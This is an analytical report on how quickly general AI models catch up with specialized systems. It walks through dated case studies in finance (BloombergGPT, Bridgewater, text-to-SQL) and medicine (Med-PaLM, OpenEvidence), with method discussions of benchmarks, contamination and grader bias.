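# How quickly general AI models overtake specialized systems

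## What counts as a specialist, a lead and catching up

A general model is a single AI model trained on broad data and used for many unrelated tasks. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The strongest general models at any given time are called frontier models. A specialist is a system built or adapted for a single domain, such as chess, medicine or weather forecasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts contributed to, makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "general-purpose AI" and "narrow AI".

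Specialists have often led general models in their own field and then lost the lead, sometimes within weeks, though some still hold it. The length of the lead matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a narrow system. A hospital that buys a specialist has wasted money if a general model it already subscribes to does the job as well within a year. The length of the lead also affects whether a society could rely on narrow AI and forgo more capable general models, which this report calls a narrow-AI regime. Such a society gives up little in the domains it has covered if specialists keep their leads, but it falls behind anyone still building general models if those leads last only months.

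Many people hold a milder version of that second interest. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) argue that national AI plans should support many types of model, because an agenda built around language models can crowd out investment in vision, robotics and scientific machine learning. They also report survey evidence that generative tools are rapidly taking over work once done by specialized systems, including facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. If this continues, some of the diversity they want governments to fund will be expensive to maintain.

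Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about visual evidence from experiments, four science-specialized models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The newest specialized model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored only 29.0%. In medicine, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that practicing physicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, preferred a specialized clinical tool to three frontier models. In computer vision, which long advanced through separate models for separate tasks, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that systems like GPT-6 Astra increasingly match reference performance on tasks that depend on interpreting what an image means.

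Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also make a theoretical case, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, that specialists should keep outperforming general models. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They reason that, with finite resources, a system that devotes everything to a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same resources over very many. They also point to negative transfer, where tasks share one model's limited capacity and training on one harms performance on another. They accept that makers of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but they expect a system that concentrates on proteins to remain better at the task.

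The argument is weakest where it assumes "the same effort", because resources are not equal in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few makers of specialists can spend that much. The tasks people pay for are also not a random draw from all possible problems. Many share structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning such tasks together can help. They also accept that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialized parts inside itself. So the theory gives a reason to expect leads, but only dated cases can show how long they last.

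### Four kinds of specialist

Some specialists are built from scratch for one task, such as the chess engine Stockfish. Others are language models that learn from one domain's text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as BloombergGPT did with finance. A third kind is made by training a general model further, as Google did when it turned PaLM 2 into the medical model Med-PaLM 2. A company can also leave a general model's parameters unchanged and build a product around it, adding retrieval (a search step that fetches documents for the model to use) and rules about what it may answer.

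OpenEvidence, the clinical tool that did well with the physicians, shows what such a product looks like to its users. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe a search bar that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a summary with linked references. When asked for a poem about medicine, the tool replies that the request is outside its scope. OpenEvidence says it uses a set of proprietary, medically specialized models, with a "conductor" that routes each question to the most relevant one. It's unclear from that description whether the models began as general models, so the tool may well combine a product layer with further training.

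Only the chess engine does not draw on general models. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) attribute Med-PaLM 2's gains partly to improvements in the general model it was built on. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT itself, but Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) report in *BloombergGPT* that roughly half of the training corpus was general text and that the design and code drew on BLOOM, an earlier general model. A product with retrieval and rules uses its underlying model every time a user asks something.

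This matters for any claim that "narrow AI" beat "general AI". When a fine-tuned medical model outscores a frontier model, a general model with some added medical training has outscored a general model without it. Such a result is weak evidence about whether anyone could have built the winner if general models didn't exist.

The line between specialist and general models is partly a choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as a general-purpose system because people can adapt such models to several tasks, including predicting how proteins interact. Here, a general model must handle unrelated tasks. Those listed for AlphaFold 3 all concern biological molecules, so it counts as a specialist.

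### What an adapted specialist starts from

An adapted specialist's base model is the general model it starts from. Developers often reserve the term for a model fresh from pretraining, but here it covers any trained general model that someone then adapts. Fine-tuning means training the base model further on material from one domain. In one form, the developer shows the model examples with good answers, such as medical questions with physicians' replies, and adjusts its parameters to make similar answers more likely. In another, the model produces its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Both forms need far less computing than pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for a leading model.

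Who can fine-tune a model depends on who has its parameters. Anybody can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anybody with the data and some computing power can turn it into a specialist. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for research and development in materials science, provides a recent example. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 36.7% before it was adapted to the domain and 55.4% afterwards, the highest result on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%. The adaptation added nearly 19 points and brought a small model from well behind the frontier to level with it, but the original model already accounted for about two-thirds of the final score.

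A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, checks its output and lets it try again. It can include a calculator, a web search and a program that runs the model's code and returns the error messages. Specialists and general models can both have scaffolds, which is one reason comparisons between them easily go wrong.

### Dating a lead

A lead begins when somebody first shows a specialist ahead of the general models of its day. The parity date is the first date on which somebody shows a general model matching or beating the best specialist on a stated measure. The lead duration is the time between the two:

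lead duration = parity date − date of the specialist's first demonstrated lead

A reopened lead begins when a new specialist pulls ahead after general models have caught up, and it has its own starting date and duration. An unfinished lead is one that still stands, so only its minimum length is known. Comparisons should include unfinished leads, because averaging only the leads that have ended would leave out the most durable ones and make leads seem shorter than they are.

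The length of a specialist's lead depends on which dates count as its start and end, and those are open to argument. In an invented example, a company announces a system for reading contracts on 1 March 2025, with a score of 80% on a public test where the best general model gets 70%. Customers can use the system from 1 June. On 1 September a new general model scores 85% on a different contract test, on which nobody has run the specialist, and several commentators declare the specialist obsolete. On 1 December researchers give that general model a search tool and better prompts, and it scores 81% on the original test. On 1 March 2026 its successor scores 81% on the original test with a plain prompt and no tools.

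| What counts as catching up | Lead counted from announcement | Lead counted from release |
|---|---|---|
| A high score on a different test (1 September 2025) | 6 months | 3 months |
| The same test, with search and better prompts (1 December 2025) | 9 months | 6 months |
| The same test, with a plain prompt and no tools (1 March 2026) | 12 months | 9 months |

The same undisputed facts about the contract reader give a lead of anywhere from three months to a year, depending on how it is measured. From here on, this report compares results on the same test where one exists, uses the earliest published result on each side, and states which tools each system had. Measured this way, the contract reader led for nine months, until a general model with search and better prompts caught up.

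Counting from the earliest published result can mislead, because a company may announce a model well before most people can use it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that OpenEvidence announced a perfect score for its new model, Darwin, on MedQA, a test built from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Darwin may have reopened a lead, but it is available by application only and most doctors cannot yet use it. A buyer should therefore care more about the release column of the table than the announcement column. Publication dates are still useful because outsiders can check them, whereas release dates are hard to pin down when access widens in stages. The date on which researchers finished their work can mislead too. Spichak (2026) recounts in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that a study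 that put general models ahead of OpenEvidence was submitted on 1 December 2025 and published on 12 June 2026. In between, the researchers added a new set of 100 clinical questions in response to reviewers, so part of the evidence did not exist when they first submitted the study.

Tools and prompts can move a parity date without any new model. GPT-4 was public in March 2023, two months before the paper on Med-PaLM 2. That November, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's MedQA score by 9 points through prompting alone, which put it ahead of the newer Med-PaLM 2. A general model's score without such help may therefore understate what it can do. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a specialist with 14 billion parameters that beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 90.7% to 86.9% on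 questions that require chaining three facts together, and by 88.0% to 82.2% on those that require five. Gemini was given no examples and was not adapted to neuroscience, and the paper says that a frontier model would probably score higher after similar training. The specialist's lead is real for someone who would use Gemini without adapting it, but it is much weaker evidence of what a determined team could achieve with Gemini.

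A comparison can be unfair even when both models take the same test. Developers train general models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. This data contamination inflates scores and can make general models appear to have caught up earlier than they did. It can also inflate specialists' scores, since most specialists start from general models. Private tests reduce the risk but are harder to use for dating. Bloomberg tested its model partly on internal tasks that it says reflect its intended uses better than public ones do, but outsiders cannot rerun those tasks each time a new general model appears. Most of the datable evidence therefore comes from public tests, which may not show how well a model would do the work a buyer needs.

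Where a source gives a margin of error, two scores count as a match if one falls within the other's margin. On *FrontierMat*, the adapted Qwen model scored 1.7 points above GPT-6 Astra, but its score is well inside the 95% confidence interval for Astra's, which runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. The materials specialist has therefore matched the frontier but has not led it to date. Where a source gives only scores, the model with the higher score leads, but a lead of a few tenths of a point deserves little weight, however long it lasts.

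## Finance: a lead lost within weeks, and a new one gained in 2026

Bloomberg, which sells data and news to financial firms, built BloombergGPT, the first large language model specialized in finance. Wu and colleagues posted a paper describing it on 30 March 2023. The model had 50.6 billion parameters, and its training corpus included 363 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of financial text, 51% of the total. Training took about 53 days on 512 chips and used 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The chip time cost about $2.67 million, according to *FinGPT* (2023), a paper about opening up financial training data.

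Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models they could run themselves: GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B. BloombergGPT scored highest on four of five public finance tests and averaged 62.5, against 54.4 for BLOOM, the best of the three. GPT-NeoX beat it by 0.2 points on the fifth test, which involves finding the names of people, places and organizations in financial agreements. BloombergGPT had a much larger lead on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, where models judge whether a text is good or bad news for a company or a country. It averaged 62.5 on these, against 35.8 for the next best model.

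None of the three models that Wu and colleagues compared with BloombergGPT was a frontier model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, but they didn't test it. They didn't even have access to GPT-3, and quoted published scores for it where they could find them. Their paper therefore shows a lead only over the open-weight models of early 2023, and BloombergGPT may never have outperformed the frontier models.

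### GPT-4 against BloombergGPT and smaller specialists

In May 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight financial datasets, five of which Bloomberg had also used (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*). For comparison, they took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and included, for each dataset, a small model trained only for that task. The table gives each system's best score, as the percentage of correct answers in the two rows on earnings reports and as F1 in the others. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

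| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 79 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject in news and posts | 88.1 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about stocks | 72.1 | 70.1 | – | 72.0 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 86.0 | 74.8 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 51.5 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
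| Finding relations between names in company filings | 46.9 | 29.5 | – | 56.3 |
| Questions on earnings reports | 78.0 | 63.9 | – | 68.9 |
| Questions on earnings reports, in conversation | 76.5 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five datasets used to test both, and even ChatGPT beat it on three. Some of these margins are unreliable. For example, Bloomberg scored the headlines task on nine labels, while Li and colleagues could only get a version with six, so GPT-4's 4-point lead there means little. GPT-4's 33-point lead on conversational questions is much more reliable because both teams used the same public question set. BloombergGPT stayed ahead of GPT-4 at finding names, a task on which it had already trailed GPT-NeoX.

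BloombergGPT's lead therefore lasted between one and two months. A stricter count gives 14 weeks, because the scores in the table come from a revised version of the study that used the models as they stood on 7 July 2023. Both figures probably overstate the lead, since GPT-4 was public before Bloomberg's paper came out. Neither figure covers Bloomberg's internal tests, where BloombergGPT's margin was largest.

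The small models did better than BloombergGPT, staying ahead of GPT-4 by about 9 points on headlines, 26 on names and 9 on relations. The best at finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method for labeling words in sequence. It learned from a handful of financial agreements in which people had marked the names by hand, and it beat BloombergGPT, which had trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text. When Li and colleagues trained the same method on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2, below every language model in the comparison.

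### Bridgewater's private labels

Three years later, the hedge fund Bridgewater built a specialized model around labels of that kind. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 30 June 2026) describes the model, which sorts documents for investors at Bridgewater. The team at Bridgewater's AIA Labs worked with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the fine-tuning service Tinker.

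They tested models on six tasks. In three, the model judges whether something is worth reading: whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. In two more, it finds where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. In the last, it decides whether a research document is all recurring boilerplate or also contains new analysis, and finds the last page of that analysis. Accuracy means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, who find the tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For instance, they consider an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, but consider one about stocks falling after he threatened China with tariffs relevant.

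Frontier models agreed with the investors about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and rephrased some of the questions. For example, the new prompt let models label an article "relevant but uninteresting", because a story such as a small company's stock market debut is financial news but of little interest to an investor who bets on whole economies. Accuracy rose to between 74% and 78%. Automatic methods for improving prompts didn't raise it further.

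| Frontier model | Date (2026) | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would rely on a system every day. The specialist, a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, reached 84.7%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, and so made 29.8% fewer mistakes. GPT-5.5 also cost 13.8 times as much to run per task, and the specialist's cost advantage could outlast its lead in accuracy.

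The team's first difficulty was getting good labels. They began with labels from outside vendors who weren't experts, and models trained on those labels did poorly. When the team read the models' reasoning, they realized that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent investors only the ones where its answer differed from the label. When a model's answer differs from a label it has just trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong. The team scored the final model on documents it had not trained on.

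This saves a lot of expert time, but it can miss mistakes that the vendors made consistently. If a model learns and repeats such a mistake, there is no disagreement, so no investor sees the document.

For the training itself, the team started with a standard method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The method then works out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

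advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces rare successes.

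GRPO alone produced a large improvement but left the model short of 80%. Three changes got it the rest of the way, and the team measured what each was worth:

| Change | What it replaced | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one batch from each task in turn | Mixing all the tasks within each batch | 12.1% |
| CISPO, a training formula that limits how strongly any single token can change the model | The standard formula | 10.1% |
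| A penalty for drifting from a "teacher", with the current model becoming the teacher whenever it reached a new best score | A teacher that stayed fixed as the original Qwen model | 3.1% |

The gains can't be added together, because each was measured by removing one part of the finished recipe while keeping the rest. Removing either of the first two changes would have dropped the model back below GPT-5.5. So expert labels weren't enough by themselves, and a less skilled team with the same labels might have had no lead.

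### Why newer models gained so little

The best score among the frontier models that Su and colleagues tested rose by just one point between February and April, then stopped rising. Claude Opus improved by 0.8 points in nearly four months. This is odd, because general models were improving quickly at almost everything else.

The most likely reason is that the missing information was never public. Newer general models have usually had more and better training, but they can't learn from it which articles Bridgewater's investors find interesting if nobody has written that down. A prompt helps only as far as the experts can put their judgment into words. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because an investor can label an article correctly without being able to say why. In its own copy of the post, Bridgewater AIA Labs credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text".

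BloombergGPT had much less of this protection. Web pages made up about 82% of the financial text in its training corpus, and writing by Bloomberg's own staff made up only 0.7% of the whole corpus. Makers of general models could therefore collect much of the same material, or something close to it.

Companies also have a reason to keep such labels private. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that a firm that gives its best data to a frontier developer may end up competing with a product built on that data. Fine-tuning an open-weight model lets the firm keep both the data and the resulting model. Thinking Machines Lab uses this as a selling point, promising in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) never to train on customers' content.

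Private taste is a less convincing explanation for the boilerplate tasks. Where boilerplate begins in an email depends more on house convention, which a frontier model could perhaps learn from a few dozen labeled examples in its prompt. The published account doesn't mention anyone trying this. The team also didn't fine-tune any of the frontier models, so the result compares a model trained on the investors' labels with models given only instructions.

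The size of the lead is also open to doubt because Bridgewater chose the tasks, wrote the prompts for the rival models and supplied the correct answers. It says other internal tasks show the same pattern, but it published only these six. As The Decoder notes, both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and Thinking Machines now lists financial judgment among the areas where its customers have beaten frontier models. The result may still be right, but the 6.5-point advantage is small enough that a better prompt or different tasks could remove a good part of it.

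The study is also old for this field, since its newest frontier model dates from May 2026. Su and colleagues say their results come from data cleared for public release, so a rerun with later models should be possible, but nobody seems to have published one by early December. Projecting from the expert-prompt scores doesn't show whether general models have caught up since, because the answer depends on which rate of improvement is used. The overall best score rose by 1 point in 11 weeks, and at that rate general models would reach 84.7% around September 2027. GPT gained 2.4 points in the 7 weeks between versions 5.4 and 5.5, and at that rate the gap would have closed by September 2026.

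Later general models do well at other financial work. On 19 November 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of the research that financial analysts do, were Claude Fable 5.2 (69.5%), Gemini 4 Neon (68.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (67.9%). Those scores don't show whether or when general models caught up on Bridgewater's tasks, because analyst research is different from sorting documents. The Bridgewater model's lead therefore counts as ongoing, at just over five months so far.

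### A second test, on a public benchmark

A team that again included Daniel Kang of AIA Labs tried a similar approach on text-to-SQL, a problem that outsiders can test for themselves. The task is to turn a question in ordinary language into SQL, the language used to query databases. Finance and many other industries need this. On 27 August 2026, the team reported in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) that its fine-tuned version of Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight general model, had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 at 12–15% of their cost.

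The frontier models scored in the mid-80s on a corrected version of BIRD, a public text-to-SQL benchmark. The specialist scored 91.4% with one attempt per question, at a cost of 3.5 cents a question. Its score rose to 93.0% when the team took the most common result from 16 attempts, which cost 56 cents a question. The specialist's single-attempt score was 8.4 points higher than that of the best earlier open-source system, which relied on an elaborate scaffold around GPT-5.2. The specialist used no such scaffold.

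Labels mattered here too, and this time the team measured their effect. The technical report *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes how experts checked 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and found errors in 61% of them. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the supposedly correct query counted tweets with more than 10. An AI reviewer flagged possible errors first. About 91% of its flags were correct, but it caught only a quarter of the errors that the experts found, so an expert examined every example before reading the AI's report, and a second expert checked the correction. About 16% of the first corrections failed that check.

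The team then trained the same Qwen model that Bridgewater used, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. The corrected labels raised its accuracy by 16% on the corrected BIRD test, and by 12% and 14% on two harder benchmarks. This comparison is better evidence for the value of expert labels than anything in the document-sorting study, because the team changed the training data and kept the base model and method the same.

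With clean data alone, the Kimi specialist scored 88.6%, already ahead of the frontier models. The rest of its gain came from fixing the reward. Training usually rewards any query that returns the right result on the example database, but a wrong query can do that by luck. In one case the model averaged item prices instead of order totals, and got the right number because every order in the database contained one item. A program that checks whether two queries are logically equivalent showed that about a third of rewarded queries were wrong in this way, so the team reduced the reward for those queries.

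They also penalized the model for skipping the required step of turning a question's hints into explicit conditions and checking its query against them. Before this change, 8 of 33 failures in a small trial came from ignoring a hint, compared with only 1 of 23 afterwards. In one case, the hint defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model counted anything below 5.

Zhu and colleagues describe the result as the first to exceed human accuracy, which they put at 92.96%. That description is generous, because the difference is 0.01 points and the human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions. The specialist's lead over frontier models is better supported, because it exceeds the margin of error, which is near 2.5 points for a test of about 500 questions.

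Members of the same team helped correct the test's answers, and they had firm views on details such as whether a query for the highest-rated film should return every film tied for first. A model trained on their corrections learns these conventions, while a frontier model has to guess them, which may explain some of the lead. The gains on the two other benchmarks suggest that the training also taught more general skill, but the team compared versions of Qwen on those and didn't include the frontier models.

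The SQL lead was a little over three months old in early December 2026 and, like the document-sorting lead, had no known parity date. The team has released its corrected examples, code and training recipes, so any developer of general models can now train on them. Bridgewater has not released its investors' judgments in the same way. If a lead lasts because its labels are private, general models should catch up on SQL first.

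## Medicine: repeated overtaking on exams, and a dispute over real questions

In 2023, specialized medical models and general models overtook each other three times in less than nine months on MedQA, a multiple-choice test modeled on the medical licensing exam.

| Paper published | System | MedQA score | Time until the next system passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2022 | Med-PaLM (specialist) | 67.2% | 12 weeks |
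| 20 March 2023 | GPT-4 (general) | 81.4% | 8 weeks |
| 16 May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (specialist) | 86.5% | 28 weeks |
| 28 November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt (general) | 90.2% | – |

Google made Med-PaLM from its general model Flan-PaLM by prompt tuning, which trains a short string of numbers that goes in front of every question and leaves the model unchanged. Med-PaLM probably never had much of a lead over Flan-PaLM. Its 67.2% came from combining several reasoned attempts at each question, while the 60.3% usually quoted for Flan-PaLM didn't, so some of the 7-point gap is due to the extra attempts. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 14 points above Med-PaLM without combining attempts. The prompt contained five sample questions with answers, and GPT-4 replied with a single letter.

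They also tested GPT-4 as it stood before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. That version scored 86.1% in March 2023, 0.4 points below what Google reported for Med-PaLM 2 two months later. The public couldn't use this version of GPT-4, so Med-PaLM 2 did lead the general models people had access to, but a general model about as strong already existed.

Medprompt, the method that ended Med-PaLM 2's lead, combines three prompting techniques. It finds practice questions similar to the one being asked and shows them to GPT-4 as examples, along with explanations that GPT-4 wrote. Then it asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. The practice questions came from MedQA's training set, so GPT-4 did get some medical material, but in the prompt rather than through fine-tuning. The 28 weeks therefore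 reflect the time it took somebody to find better prompts rather than the time general models needed to improve.

### General models against clinical tools

By 2025, most of the specialized AI systems that doctors used were products with retrieval, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which Wolters Kluwer built on its medical reference work. On 1 December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at NYU Langone Health posted the first results of a comparison between these two tools and general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed both tools on 1,000 test items.

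The version that *Nature Medicine* published on 12 June 2026 used newer general models. Half of its 1,000 test items came from MedQA and half from HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI. Physicians helped to write HealthBench, but AI models grade the answers. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores:

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
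|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Gemini answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, but Claude answered only 3 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap is much larger on HealthBench, where every general model scored at least 14 points higher than OpenEvidence.

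The third part used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked an internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three clinicians rating each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The researchers also included the AI summary that Google shows above its search results, since doctors often see it. The three general models scored clearly higher than the other systems on average and also won on most individual questions. OpenEvidence and UpToDate did about as well as Google's free summary. According to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post from the competing vendor iatroX, OpenEvidence's particular weakness was clarity rather than medical knowledge.

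Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, thinks retrieval may be part of the problem. He told STAT News that a tool can fetch the wrong references and base its answer on them (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). The companies don't publish how their tools work, so outsiders can't test whether turning off retrieval would improve the answers.

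An experiment with other models supports a narrower version of his explanation. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked seven models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A panel of AI models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. Every model scored higher when given the abstracts of the underlying studies than when working from memory. Google's general model Gemma, for example, rose from 1.77 to 2.58. But when the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, every model relied on the false claims and scored about 1. Retrieval therefore usually helps but does serious harm when the documents are wrong, so Oermann's explanation depends on how often the clinical tools fetch bad documents.

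In the same experiment, MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma when both answered from memory, but only 0.14 points higher when both had the right abstracts. Much of what medical training had added was also available from the abstracts.

### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence, which investors valued at $12 billion early in 2026, wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said they had asked to use its system to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and NYU required, but he declined to say more. A grudge could have influenced which questions the team chose, but it is less likely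 to have affected the clinicians' ratings, because the clinicians didn't know which system had produced each answer.

The company's objections to the method are more useful. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, said that data contamination favored the general models because OpenEvidence had kept the public tests out of its own training data. That is a fair worry about MedQA, which has been public for years. But OpenEvidence has also used the test to promote itself, and was publicizing Darwin's perfect score on 8 September 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If contamination makes the test worthless, that score is worthless too. If the score does count, general models led on MedQA for 40 weeks from the NYU team's first results before a specialist passed them again.

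OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes OpenEvidence's example of an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, added that AI graders tend to favor answers that resemble their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a bias of this kind. Eight general models answered 620 questions from physicians, then each model ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it.

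Three AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the NYU study, so this bias may have inflated the general models' scores, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge answers from OpenEvidence and from one another. The three models mostly agreed with physicians, who had chosen OpenEvidence as the best system. AI graders can evidently rate a clinical tool above general models when its answers suit the test.

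The 100 questions from NYU physicians were private and graded by humans, so neither contamination nor AI grading affects them. But the team published only samples, so outsiders can't check the selection. UpToDate called the set too small and impossible to reproduce. Two researchers who weren't involved, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, still found this part of the study the most convincing, though Ghassemi cautioned that ratings of a whole answer favor general models because they write more fluently.

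### A second study, on OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The resulting study, by Feng and colleagues, was public before the end of June. It used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit graders, and 149 finished the evaluation. Each saw a question from their own specialty with answers from two of four systems, and chose the better answer on each of five qualities. None of the researchers had ties to OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians.

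The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

A system that physicians always prefer scores 100%, and one whose wins and losses balance scores 0%.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

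OpenEvidence also led on completeness, ease of verification, and source quality, where its margin was widest (38.8%). Many comparisons were ties. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40%.

GPT-5.5 may have come last partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. Graders' loyalty to OpenEvidence can't fully explain its lead either. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without one also preferred it, by a smaller margin.

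### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | Physicians using NYU's internal GPT | Physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Rating each answer separately | Choosing between two answers |
| Qualities judged | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of verifying, completeness |
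| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Typing in each question by hand | Automated, through an API |

Changes in the general models can't explain the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in the first study and lost to it in the second. The other two general models were newer in the second study, but they also lost. OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests, but it doesn't publish version numbers, so outsiders can't tell.

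The two studies' results differ partly because of the questions they used. Each study drew its real questions from people who had chosen one kind of tool, and doctors use the two kinds differently. NYU's physicians typed short questions into GPT, according to Oermann, while the questions in the second study were far longer. Rodman looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general model when he wants a second opinion. Feng and colleagues' comparison gives a partial measure of how much a tool benefits from being tested on its own users' questions. When they repeated it on 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7% to 14.1%.

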